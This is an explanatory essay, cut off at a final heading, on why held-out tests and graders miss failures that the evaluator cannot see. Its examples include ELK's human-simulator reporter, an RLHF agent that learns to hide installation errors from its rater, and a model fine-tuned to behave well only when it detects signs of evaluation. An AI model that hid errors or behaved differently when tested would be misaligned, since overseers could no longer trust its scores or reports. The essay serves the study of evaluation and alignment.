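# Why held-out tests miss the failures their designer cannot detect

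## What a held-out test measures, and the argument about its limits

A large language model learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. It can then continue almost any document, so developers add a second stage, post-training, to shape how it behaves as an assistant. Some misbehaviour usually survives, such as flattering users or confidently stating invented facts. Developers then try to train this out, and they check whether they have succeeded with a held-out test, a set of cases they kept out of the training.

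Held-out testing is ordinary good practice throughout machine learning. Its weakness is that the people who made the fix, or people with the same abilities and tools, usually write the test cases, decide what counts as a right answer and grade the results. The test will therefore miss any failure they cannot recognise.

### From ratings to a held-out test

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company post-trains its models. Developers first train a model on ideal responses written by humans or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, the developers rate its answers using a set of reward signals, and they adjust the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The ratings can come directly from people or from a reward model,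 which is a second model that scores outputs.

A fix applies the same training method to a misbehaviour that someone has already observed. Developers gather prompts that bring it out, mark the good and bad answers, and train the model on those marks. A good score on those prompts proves little, because the model may have learned how to answer them and nothing else, so developers also run a held-out test, using cases that differ from the training cases. If the model improves on these too, the improvement has transferred, and the developers have some reason to think that the model learned a general lesson.

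*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is an example of careful held-out testing. The researchers had AI agents devise fixes for ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, the agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test cases). The agents never saw one further benchmark, which was held out, and the operating system blocked them from its data. For all ten failures, the top-ranked fix beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks could already measure, and they contrast these with tasks where flawed human judgement would let errors through.

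Holding cases back changes which prompts the model is trained on, but not the people and tools that judge its outputs. In *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) points out that reward models and evaluation metrics both rate outputs, but belong to two research fields that have little contact and repeat each other's mistakes. Both, for instance, can rely on spurious correlations. If a grader mistakes a confident tone for accuracy during training, and a similar grader scores the test, a confident but inaccurate model will score well in both.

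### Where the evaluator's abilities enter

In an invented example, a company finds that its assistant flatters people who show it their business plans. Three raters write 1,000 prompts, each a single message with a plan attached, and note each plan's main weakness. An acceptable answer names that weakness and avoids gushing. The company trains the assistant on 800 prompts and holds back 200. Before this training, the raters object to 80 of the 200 held-out answers. Afterwards they object to 4, and the company reports a 98% pass rate.

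The raters' abilities first affected this test through their choice of situations. They had met the problem in single messages, so they wrote single messages. If the model now criticises a plan properly but takes everything back once the user has objected three times, any of the raters would spot the failure immediately on seeing it, but none of their prompts would produce it. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, describe a similar "familiarity blind spot" in companies' internal red teams, the groups that attack a model to find its faults. These teams consist mostly of adult technical professionals, who try the failures they can imagine from their own position. A prompt that a security researcher recognises as manipulation may look like harmless chat to a child. Williams and Scurrell base their argument on documented incidents and do not compare teams experimentally,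 but the effect of another design choice, the test format, has been measured. According to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats, and nobody can predict the size of the gap from one format alone.

The raters, who are not accountants, also decided what the right answers were. For a plan that will run out of cash in its fourth month, they wrote "crowded market", so the model can mention the crowded market, encourage the user and score full marks without mentioning the cash shortfall. There is no official answer key for flattery to correct them. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) observes that sycophancy is hard to measure "when there is no right answer to violate". Factual questions do have right answers, but the scoring rule can still be wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that most mainstream evaluations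 reward models for making things up because they penalise honest expressions of uncertainty.

Finally, raters can miss a failure when they grade the answers. For some of the plans, the raters did note the cash problem, and the model's answer mildly suggests keeping an eye on cash flow in the middle of a warm paragraph. The raters mark the problem as identified, even though a user would come away encouraged.

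Research on how people perceive flattery makes this slip plausible. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants judged answers that ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic. Perceived sycophancy rose with the intended level, but in most conditions participants gave the highest warmth ratings to the middle level, where the answer validates the user but keeps some balance and analysis. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. This does not fully match the first study, where people marked heavy flattery down. Neither study tested a fix, but a fix graded by people like these would probably remove the gushing flattery and leave the tactful kind.

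Language-model judges, which developers often use in place of human graders, also have blind spots. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), models wrote a missing section of a real academic paper, and a judge compared the result with what the human experts had written. The judge preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the writer and the judge's set-up. When it scored against a fixed rubric, the model won every time. Whether expert prose is always better is debatable, but training on such a judge would risk producing more of whatever it wrongly prefers. Rubrics tuned on good human writing reversed the result, so the problem was with those particular judges. *OSReward* (2026) finds that even the best judge of computer-operating agents scores about 90% on whether a run succeeded but only in the low sixties on how well the agent did it. When rating whether the agent's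 actions served the instruction, judges give the top rating almost regardless of the run.

Something close to the invented case happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. This was a general update, not a fix for flattery, but the checks failed in a similar way. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Before launch, it also tried the update on a small number of users, and it judges such trials partly by the same clicks. Users' approval therefore helped both to train the model and to clear it for launch. The other evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for launch tracked sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly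 off.

### Two ways to miss a failure

A held-out test can miss a failure in two ways. In a situation gap, the test never contains the circumstances in which the failure occurs, as with the model that gives way after three objections. In a grading gap, the failure occurs in the test but the evaluator scores it as acceptable, as with the hidden cash problem. People sometimes say that evaluators "cannot sample" the failures they cannot detect, which doesn't distinguish between the two gaps.

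The difference matters in practice because companies can keep their test outputs. Suppose an accountant rereads the 200 stored answers a year later and finds 30 that the raters passed despite a hidden fatal flaw. The raters then caught only 4 of the 34 real failures in the test, and the true pass rate was 83%. Rereading the answers won't reveal the collapse after three objections, however, so somebody has to write new prompts to find it.

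Published criticisms of testing tend to concern one gap or the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a situation gap when it warns that tests before release cannot anticipate every way a model might fail. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes a grading gap, in which evaluators reward a plausible answer without asking whether the model had enough information to answer responsibly. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) concerns both. It mainly claims that common remedies can hide misbehaviour behind contextual triggers, so a test without the trigger does not detect it. It also prints the instructions for its language-model judge, which include a label for answers that consist of unrelated computer code. The researchers could add that label because they had already seen the models sometimes give such answers.

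"Undetectable" here means undetectable by a given evaluator, with given tools, at a given time. The accountant, for example, can see failures that the raters miss. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, also defines blindness relative to the measurements in use. A system is evaluation-blind when it is failing and none of the measurements its operators have deployed shows it. Bajaj calls the blindness incidental if some available measurement would have caught the failure, and structural if none could. Even when the blindness is structural, someone may find the failure by other means. In Bajaj's example, a bug in a widely used training library corrupted the training calculations while every curve looked healthy. Nothing inside the training run could have exposed the bug, but a contributor found it by comparing the code with a published specification.

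### The argument, step by step

With these terms in place the argument is short.

1. To make a fix, developers reward the outputs that their evaluator accepts and penalise those that the evaluator marks as failures.
2. An undetectable failure therefore earns the same reward as a good answer, and training puts no direct pressure on the model to drop it.
3. The same evaluator, or one with the same abilities and tools, chooses the held-out cases, decides the right answers and grades the outputs.
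4. So an undetectable failure either never arises in the test or arises and passes.
5. Either way, the score comes out the same whether the fix removed that failure or left it in place.
6. Successful transfer therefore shows that the fix generalizes across visible forms of the misbehaviour, the forms that the evaluator would recognise on meeting them, and only across those.

If anything, step 6 overstates what transfer covers. The raters would have recognised the collapse after three objections, so it counts as a visible failure, but the test missed it. Strictly, transfer covers only the visible forms that the chosen situations can bring out.

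Steps 4 and 5 are nearly true by definition, so the argument is easier to challenge at step 3 or at the move from step 5 to step 6. Step 3 stops being true as soon as an evaluator with different abilities or tools runs the test. The move from step 5 to step 6 assumes that a drop in visible failures is no evidence about the hidden ones.

### How much follows

The strong conclusion that passing a held-out test gives no information about undetectable failures requires an extra premise, that these failures are unrelated to the ones an evaluator can see, which is often doubtful. If the assistant flatters because training on ratings rewarded it for pleasing people, then weakening that tendency should make it both gush less and hide fewer cash problems. A drop in gushing would then be some evidence that it hides fewer cash problems.

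Training that reduces the visible failures can also increase the hidden ones. The raters punish gushing but not omissions, so the easiest way for training to satisfy them may be to replace gushing with omissions. The score improves either way, so it cannot show on its own whether the hidden failures rose or fell. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally treats the extreme case, in which a model has learned to report whatever its evaluator would believe.

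The weak version of the argument, which is hard to dispute, claims only that the test supports less than the score suggests. A score of "98% free of flattery" means that these three raters objected to 2% of the answers. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, similarly argues that when models can pick up signs of being tested, good behaviour in a finite test narrows the possibilities to a class of models that all behave alike there, but cannot single out the well-behaved one. Santos-Grueiro adds that such tests still expose concrete failures and put bounds on behaviour within the conditions tested.

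Evaluators are usually just worse at detecting some failures than others, but the strong version also treats detection as all or nothing. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that a judging model picked the better of two answers 87.7% of the time on questions where it could improve an answer unaided, and 72.2% of the time on questions where it could do so only with a user's feedback. The lower figure is still well above the 50% expected from guessing.

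How much the limit matters today depends on how many failures the evaluators actually in use cannot detect. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from an internal document at the AI company Anthropic, argues that developers can find a problem and train it away when a human can read a transcript and see what is wrong, and that this is mostly the case for current models. The essay's main concern is later systems whose work is too complex for anyone to check. This seems right when the best available reader checks the transcript, but too optimistic for a typical reader. An accountant could have caught the cash problem, but none of the company's raters was an accountant.

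### Leakage, rarity and models that recognise a test

Three better-known troubles with testing look similar and have different remedies.

Test cases may leak into training data. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) shows the effect with small models trained directly on benchmark material. One of them, BART, scored above 95% on scenarios it had seen, but 8.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, when the researchers left that exam out of its training. Keeping the test secret prevents this, which is why Chen and colleagues hid their benchmark. But the business-plan raters would still miss the cash problem even if they kept their 200 prompts secret.

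The failure may also be too rare for the sample. A fault that appears once in 10,000 conversations will probably not appear in 200. A bigger test can fix that, but it can't fix a grading gap. If the raters wrongly pass 30 answers in 200, they will wrongly pass about 3,000 in 20,000, and the company will be much more confident in the same inflated 98% score.

Finally, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that some leading systems can recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour accordingly, and OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, argues that more and harder testing may not help against such a model, because it can misbehave only when it sees signs that it is in real use. This situation gap could cause even a perfect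 grader to miss the misbehaviour. The argument about evaluators applies even if the model cannot recognise a test. An assistant unaware of the test would still leave out the cash problem, and the raters would still pass it.

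## Theory: why two different models can earn the same score

Raters who cannot see cash problems give the same score to an assistant that still hides them and one that has stopped hiding them. Theorists have asked when two models will tie in this way and whether more data from the same raters could tell them apart. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) approached the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* through a thought experiment about a guarded diamond.

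### The guarded diamond

An AI system protects a diamond in a building full of sensors, locks and other machinery. Its predictor takes the current camera picture and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge whether a forecast video looks good, and the system searches for actions whose forecasts they would like. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. If the system lets a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or put up a screen that shows an untouched room, the video will look just as good as if the thief had been stopped.

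To forecast that video correctly, though, the predictor must represent the screen somewhere in its internal calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second component, the reporter, which reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" An honest reporter would let people reject the tampering without understanding how it worked.

Training a reporter requires correct answers, and people can only give them for situations they understand. So the developers use episodes in which a weak AI runs the machinery and any tampering is obvious. They hope that a reporter trained on these easy episodes will also answer honestly about the hard ones, and a fix for flattery relies on the same hope.

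At least two very different reporters would fit the training data:

- The direct translator takes the predictor's own picture of the world and puts it into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether that is on the pedestal.
- The human simulator uses only the forecast video and the list of actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

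If a clumsy thief carries the diamond off in full view, both reporters answer that it is gone. If a skilled thief puts up a perfect screen, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is safe. Training never includes the perfect screen, because nobody could label it. The two reporters therefore give the same answers throughout training and have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

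The business-plan assistant could likewise learn to name either a plan's main weakness or the weakness the raters would pick. On plans the raters understand, nobody could tell which it had learned.

### Why the same people's test cases leave the tie in place

Suppose the developers hold back 200 questions that the same people labelled. If all 200 concern episodes that people understand, both reporters score 100%.

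Suppose that 10 of the 200 episodes involve a convincing glass replica, and the labellers mark the diamond as safe in all 10. The human simulator makes the same mistake and scores 200 out of 200, while the direct translator answers correctly and scores 190. A developer who chooses between them on the held-out score will reject the honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues point out that training has the same bias, because a reporter that copies human mistakes fits human labels better than one that doesn't.

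Labelling errors favour the simulator only when they follow from what labellers can see, such as mistaking a good replica for the real thing. A second labeller with the same training would probably repeat these errors, so averaging over more labellers would not remove them. If a tired labeller instead clicks the wrong button at random, neither reporter can anticipate it and both lose a point.

Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside, since the two reporters tie even with perfect labels. They look for richer data that would break the tie. One idea is to have a trusted person run the machinery, try to fool other people, and then label the episode truthfully. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator considers three of them and bases a plan on one. An observer who watches the video thinks of three different flaws, finds no sign of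 them, and concludes that nothing happened. A reporter that simulates the observer gets the question wrong, so the direct translator scores higher.

But a third kind of reporter also matches the operator's labels. It reasons as an extremely patient human would, checking for all 100 flaws, and fails only when the system exploits something no human understands. The report's example is an obscure fact about transistors that lets an attacker corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look innocent. The operator's labels still help, because the reporter now catches every trick a person could have devised, where before it caught only what a casual observer would notice.

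AI assistants could raise the limit by teaching people more about the world. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would close the gap with a reasonable amount of computing power, because training an assistant to explain everything the predictor has learned might take far more than training the predictor did. They compare a model that predicts how a protein folds with one that can also explain why.

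The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a 2022 follow-up to its original report, describes two cases in which the camera shows exactly the same video, but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both cases, while the direct translator can answer differently. A test containing both cases would separate the two reporters, provided that whoever wrote the answer key had some way of knowing about the theft other than the video.

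### Raters who see only part of what happened

Nobody has built the reporter that the diamond story assumes, but *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves similar results for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method in which people compare a model's outputs and training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

In their set-up, a model produces a full sequence of events, s, with a true value G(s). The rater sees only some of it, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what probably happened. The rater then compares two logs and tends to prefer the one with the higher expected value under that belief. The bigger the difference in expected value, the more reliably the rater picks the better log. If the rater saw everything, enough comparisons would determine G up to an added constant, and the constant makes no difference to which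 behaviour is best. When the rater sees only part, ordinary RLHF still treats the choices as if they came from someone who saw it all. It therefore maximises a different quantity:

G_obs(s) = the average of G over everything the rater thinks may have happened, given what s let the rater see.

The simplest example is a software installation. An agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on graphics chips. Installing the drivers earns 1 point. Installing CUDA earns another 10, but the agent loses 5 if that installation fails. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. The rater dislikes hidden failures, so a hidden failure lowers the score by 1 point more than an open one.

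Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. If a log has entries for the drivers but not for CUDA, the agent may have sensibly stopped after the drivers, which is worth 1, or it may have failed to install CUDA and hidden the failure, which is worth −5. If the rater thinks these equally likely, they will value the log at −2. They will value an openly logged failure correctly, at −4. Hiding a failure therefore makes it look 2 points better, although it is really 1 point worse.

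| What the agent does after the drivers | True average value | Average value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training on this rater's choices produces an agent that hides its errors, as Lang and colleagues found when they ran the example with a simulated rater. A held-out test wouldn't help, because if the same rater graded new installations from the same kind of log, the agent that hides errors would again average 4.5 and the one that shows them 3.5.

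A rater who can't see hidden errors can still deter the agent from hiding them by suspecting them strongly enough and penalizing them enough. With these numbers, the agent stops hiding errors once the rater believes the chance that a silent log means a hidden failure is above 5/6, or about 83%. If the rater deducts 20 more points for a hidden failure than for an open one, the threshold drops to 20%.

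Lang and colleagues call this behaviour deceptive inflation. A model shows it when, compared with the best possible model, the rater overestimates it by more on average and it looks better to the rater. The opposite fault is overjustification, where the model gives up real value to keep the rater from underestimating it. In their second example, the agent installs NumPy, a Python library, and the normal log shows nothing when the installation succeeds. A rater who doubts that silence means success will train the agent to print a long report that the rater doesn't want to read. Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only two ways to go wrong when what the rater sees depends only on what happened, with no random noise. In that case, any model that the rater judges best but that is not truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, when compared with a truly best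 model that RLHF would have passed over.

Ordinary RLHF ignores the rater's limited view, which is part of the problem, so Lang and colleagues ask what happens if the training method is given an exact model of what the rater sees and believes. This is enough in the NumPy example, where the rater's choices then determine the true values and the corrected method finds the best behaviour. It is not enough in the CUDA example, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. The rater's choices therefore determine only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the rater thinks the two equally likely, adding 100 points to success with error messages off and subtracting 100 from success with them on would predict every one of the rater's choices just as well. An agent trained on those values would switch off error messages every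 time. With the numbers in the table, the corrected method still produced the agent that hides errors.

By the general theorem, the feedback is consistent with every alternative of the form G + G′ + c. Here c is a constant, and G′ is any change in values that some assignment of rewards to individual states could produce and that averages to zero under the rater's beliefs for every possible log. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity. If the only such change is zero, the feedback determines the values up to a constant, and small mistakes about what the rater believes cause only small errors in the values. If there are others, more feedback from that rater cannot distinguish between them, and the training method has to rely on some assumption from outside the data.

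Unlike real people, the rater in the model computes expected values and holds beliefs about every detail of a complex system. But it judges each log without knowing how the agent usually behaves, and this limitation matters for testing. Lang and colleagues note that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the agent behaves and how the environment works would not be fooled on average. A real tester could get partway to that knowledge by reading 200 logs together. If CUDA usually fails half the time, the tester should notice when none of the logs records a failure.

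### Two preprints on the limits of testing

The diamond and CUDA log examples both involve people who see too little. Two preprints from February 2026 prove limits on testing that apply even when the grader judges every answer correctly.

Santos-Grueiro treats alignment testing as a problem of identification. A test can verify a claim about a model only if no rival claim predicts the same distribution of test results. The proof that a test cannot tell aligned models from merely compliant ones assumes that the test is finite and relies on behaviour alone. It also assumes that the model has access to a signal that correlates with being tested, and that the model is flexible enough to act on it.

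The signal can be weak, such as the typical length or wording of test prompts. The model need not be pursuing any goal when it responds to the signal; it might simply have overfitted to the style of test prompts. To show that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, using only ordinary supervised training. The model learned to comply when a prompt contained explicit signs of evaluation and to behave differently when a prompt with the same meaning left them out. This proves that somebody can build such a model on purpose, but it doesn't show how often normal training produces one by accident.

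Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, asks how wrong an estimate of real-world risk can be when the tester only sees inputs and outputs. The model has a trigger, some kind of input that sets off bad behaviour. The trigger is rare in testing, with probability ε, but common in use, with probability δ. One of the examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow and whose owner lives somewhere snowy. If the tester draws m random test cases, and bad behaviour raises the average harm by L, then any method of estimating the risk can be off by an average of at least

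(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m.

Suppose the trigger appears in one test prompt in 10,000 but in half of real conversations, and always causes the maximum harm (L = 1). If a tester draws 1,000 prompts, the formula gives 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11. The model could be a safe one with no risk or an unsafe one with a risk of 50%, and for at least one of them the tester's estimate will be off by an average of 11 percentage points or more. The tester would need about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once.

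These figures depend on the tester drawing prompts at random. Srivastava also proves a bound for adaptive testers, who choose each prompt based on earlier answers, but it is far weaker, guaranteeing an error of only about 0.002 percentage points with the same numbers. Srivastava has to assume a cryptographic trigger that only someone with a secret key can find to get a large gap against an adaptive tester. That assumption might fit a deliberate backdoor, but it is unlikely to fit a leftover habit of flattery.

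Srivastava's main result concerns contexts that the test rarely samples, not failures that the evaluator cannot recognise. It assumes that a triggered answer from the unsafe model never resembles anything the safe model would produce. A single triggered answer therefore identifies the unsafe model, and a bigger test helps. One of Srivastava's supporting lemmas does apply to grading gaps. If two models differ in risk by Δ, the average error over the two is at least (Δ/4) × (1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the evidence for one model differs from the evidence for the other. TV ranges from 0, when the evidence looks the same for both models, to 1, when there is no overlap.

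Suppose one business-plan assistant fails on 2% of plans, and the raters notice every failure. Another fails on 17%, but the raters notice only the failures on the same 2% of plans. If the marks are the only evidence, the two assistants look the same however many answers the raters grade. The total variation distance (TV) between their distributions of marks is therefore 0, and any estimate of the failure rate must be off by at least 3.75 percentage points on average.

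### Does training favour the honest model?

So far, this shows only that an honest model and a merely convincing one can earn the same score. A defender of held-out tests can reply that equal scores don't make the two equally likely. Countless strange rules fit any finite set of data, yet machine learning often works on new cases because training tends to produce some rules much more readily than others. If training produces honest solutions more readily than simulations of the evaluator, a model that passes will usually be honest.

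The logic of this reply is correct. Suppose a developer thinks, before testing, that a fix has a 30% chance of producing an honest model, a 10% chance of producing one that is merely convincing, and a 60% chance of failing in ways the raters would notice. If the model passes, that rules out the last possibility, so the chance of an honest model rises to 75% and the chance of a merely convincing one to 25%. But an honest model was three times as likely as a merely convincing one before the test, and it still is afterwards. That ratio comes entirely from the developer's belief about training, which the test did not check.

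Christiano and colleagues called it "prima facie plausible" that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly. The predictor already represents what is going on, and translating that into words may be the natural way to answer a question. The human simulator also seems more complicated, because it needs a complete model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only to locate a few human concepts inside the predictor. If training favors simple solutions, it might produce the honest reporter.

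They then looked for cases where this fails. The complexity of a human's picture of the world is fixed, but the predictor can grow without limit. If it represents the room as individual atoms, the rule for translating those atoms into "the diamond is on the pedestal" may be longer than the rule for simulating a person. They were more hopeful about penalising slow computation, because the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, while the human simulator has to do its own reasoning from the video. They could not rule out that some well-chosen set of training questions would give the direct translator a decisive advantage in speed.

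The Alignment Research Center's contest in early 2022 brought in 197 further proposals. In one of them, a thief puts up the fake screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two camera frames. Each theft hardly differs from the last, so the direct translator's answers hardly change. The human simulator reports the first nine thefts, but on the tenth attempt it reports that all is well. Developers could therefore penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. The center gave this idea a prize, but answered that a predictor might store facts in something like sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence is a tiny change with a large effect on its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

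These ideas failed by a worst-case standard. The Center rejects a proposal if there is a single coherent counterexample, however unlikely. That is a reasonable way to look for a method that will still work on vastly more capable systems, but the failures are weak evidence of how often ordinary training goes wrong.

The argument from simplicity is probably weaker for language models than for the diamond example. The human simulator looked complicated because it had to build a model of human reasoning from scratch. A language model spends most of its training learning to predict what people write, so it has already done much of that work before anyone begins a fix.

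Experiments can test, at least indirectly, what training favours. Nobody can check whether a model generalizes well to questions that nobody can grade, so in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) use questions with known answers as stand-ins. They train a reward model to pick the better of two answers on one kind of instruction, then test it on another kind where the right choice is known. They built 69 such pairings and used LLaMA models.

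Some of the results seem to strongly support the hopeful view. A model trained to judge answers about Python programming judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Another, trained on easy visual pattern puzzles, reached 75% on much harder ones. A developer who saw only these numbers might well conclude that the models had learned to recognise which answer follows the instruction.

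Clymer and colleagues then wrote test cases to catch particular wrong lessons. One set of prompts gives a simple instruction and mentions a reward, such as $100, for disobeying it. Reward models trained on ordinary examples often got these wrong. The researchers conclude that the models had learned to favour answers that sound like a typical person on the internet, who would presumably take the money. The models generally preferred predictable text, which partly explains why they did so well on apparently distant subjects such as history. A correct answer about history is usually also the more predictable one, so the history test could not distinguish a model that had learned to favour correct answers from one that had learned to favour predictable ones.

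The history test was a held-out test, and it seemed demanding because programming and history have little in common. The bribe prompts did better because their designers already suspected a specific alternative and knew the right answer. Techniques that work on a model's internal activations generalized somewhat better than standard fine-tuning, but on 6 of the 15 hardest pairings they did about as well as guessing or worse.

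This evidence is early and limited. The models are three years old, far weaker than current ones, and were classifiers that choose between two answers. Clymer and colleagues say the results need not extend to models that write their own. ChatGPT generated much of the data, although a student who checked samples from seven of the datasets agreed with 94% of the labels. Most importantly, people could check all of the answers. The experiments therefore show that training can teach a model a lesson its designers did not intend, and that broad transfer can hide this, but not that the unintended lesson is usually a simulation of the evaluator.

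## Arithmetic: what a clean result rules out, and what a second team adds

Developers usually see only how many of a model's answers their evaluator marked as failures. Even if that number is zero, the true failure rate could be high if the evaluator misses most failures. How much a zero rules out therefore depends on the evaluator's sensitivity, which is the share of actual failures that it marks as failures.

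### A test with no failures

Say that a model fails on a fraction r of cases, and the evaluator notices a fraction s of those failures. Each case then has a chance of r × s of producing a failure that the evaluator notices. If the test has n cases, drawn at random from the situations that matter, the chance that the evaluator notices nothing is

(1 − r × s)^n.

A 95% upper limit on r is the failure rate at which a clean test would be only 5% likely. When r × s is small, the expression above is close to e^(−n × r × s), which falls to 5% when n × r × s is about 3. A clean test therefore supports the claim that

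r < 3 / (n × s).

For a test of 3,000 cases, the limits are:

| Evaluator's sensitivity (s) | Upper limit on the true failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% |
| 0.9 | 0.11% |
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.02 | 5% |
| 0 | none |

An evaluator with a sensitivity of 0 would report a clean test even if the model failed every time.

In the invented business-plan example, the accountant reread the answers and found that the raters had caught 4 of the 34 real failures, a sensitivity of about 12%. At that sensitivity, if the raters had objected to none of the 200 answers, the formula would give an upper limit of about 13% on the true failure rate. The raters don't know their own sensitivity, so they would probably assume it was 100% and claim a limit of 1.5%.

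A bigger test can make up for low sensitivity, but only if the company knows how low the sensitivity is. An evaluator who notices one failure in ten needs 30,000 clean cases to support the same 0.1% limit on the failure rate that a perfect evaluator could support with 3,000. If the evaluator really notices only one in a hundred, the 30,000 cases support a limit of 1%.

The formula also covers situation gaps, as long as failures the test never provokes are counted as missed when calculating s. If a model fails only in long conversations and the test contains only single messages, s is zero, however carefully the raters read.

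### Correcting the score

Most tests find some failures, and most evaluators also object to some good answers. Epidemiologists have the same problem with screening tests. Rogan and Gladen showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and gave a correction.

Let m be the share of answers that the evaluator marks as failures, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of good answers that it wrongly marks. The marks come partly from real failures and partly from false alarms:

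m = s × r + f × (1 − r).

Solving for the true failure rate gives

r = (m − f) / (s − f).

Suppose the business-plan raters marked 2% of the answers as failures and raised no false alarms. With a sensitivity of s = 4/34, the corrected failure rate is 17%, or 34 answers in 200, which is right. The company can make this correction only because the accountant measured the raters' sensitivity. If the raters had checked their marks against their own opinion of the right answers, they would have found a sensitivity of 100%, and the correction would have left the failure rate at 2%.

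*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language-model judges. People and the judge both grade a calibration set, a sample of answers used to measure the judge's error rates, and the paper defines the human verdict as the truth. That makes sense if the people are better graders than the judge, but the corrected score estimates only the score those people would have given if they had graded every answer.

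Calibration can even make a good judge's estimate worse. Suppose a judge as capable as the accountant marks all 34 bad answers, and the company calibrates it against the raters. By their labels, the judge has caught all 4 failures and raised 30 false alarms on the other 196 answers, a false-alarm rate of 15.3%. The formula then changes the estimated failure rate from 17%, which was correct, to (17% − 15.3%) / (100% − 15.3%), or 2%.

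Actual judges are often far less capable than this. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but wrongly rejected about 16% of the valid feedback.

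Overall accuracy hides this weakness because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that catches 25% of invalid feedback and passes 96% of valid feedback would agree with the experts 91% of the time. A judge that passed everything would agree 92.5% of the time. The first judge would mark 5.6% of the feedback as invalid, which is fairly close to the true rate, but about two thirds of those marks would be false alarms.

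Jain and colleagues also tried to estimate every judge's error rates and every writer's true score together from the pattern of verdicts. Without any human labels, the largest error in a writer's score was 15.8 percentage points. It fell to 1.2 points when they added expert labels for five of the six writers, which took the experts about 200 hours to produce. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may catch more, but their developers would still need a better grader to find out how much more.

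Even with good labels, the correction becomes unstable when s is close to f, because it divides by their difference. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) works out what this means for a developer who wants to certify that a model fails less often than some limit. The developer has to translate the limit into the rate at which this particular judge would mark answers. Suppose the limit is 1%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 25% and a false-alarm rate of 4%. The judge would mark 4% of a perfect model's answers and 4.21% of the answers from a model that fails 1% of the time, so the decision depends on a difference of 0.21 percentage points. If people checked 1,000 good answers to estimate the false-alarm rate, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.6 points. Feng and colleagues allow for such uncertainty by lowering the rate of marks a model must stay under, so that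 a bad model seldom passes. In this example, even a perfect model would usually fail their test.

### Assuming limits on the judge's errors

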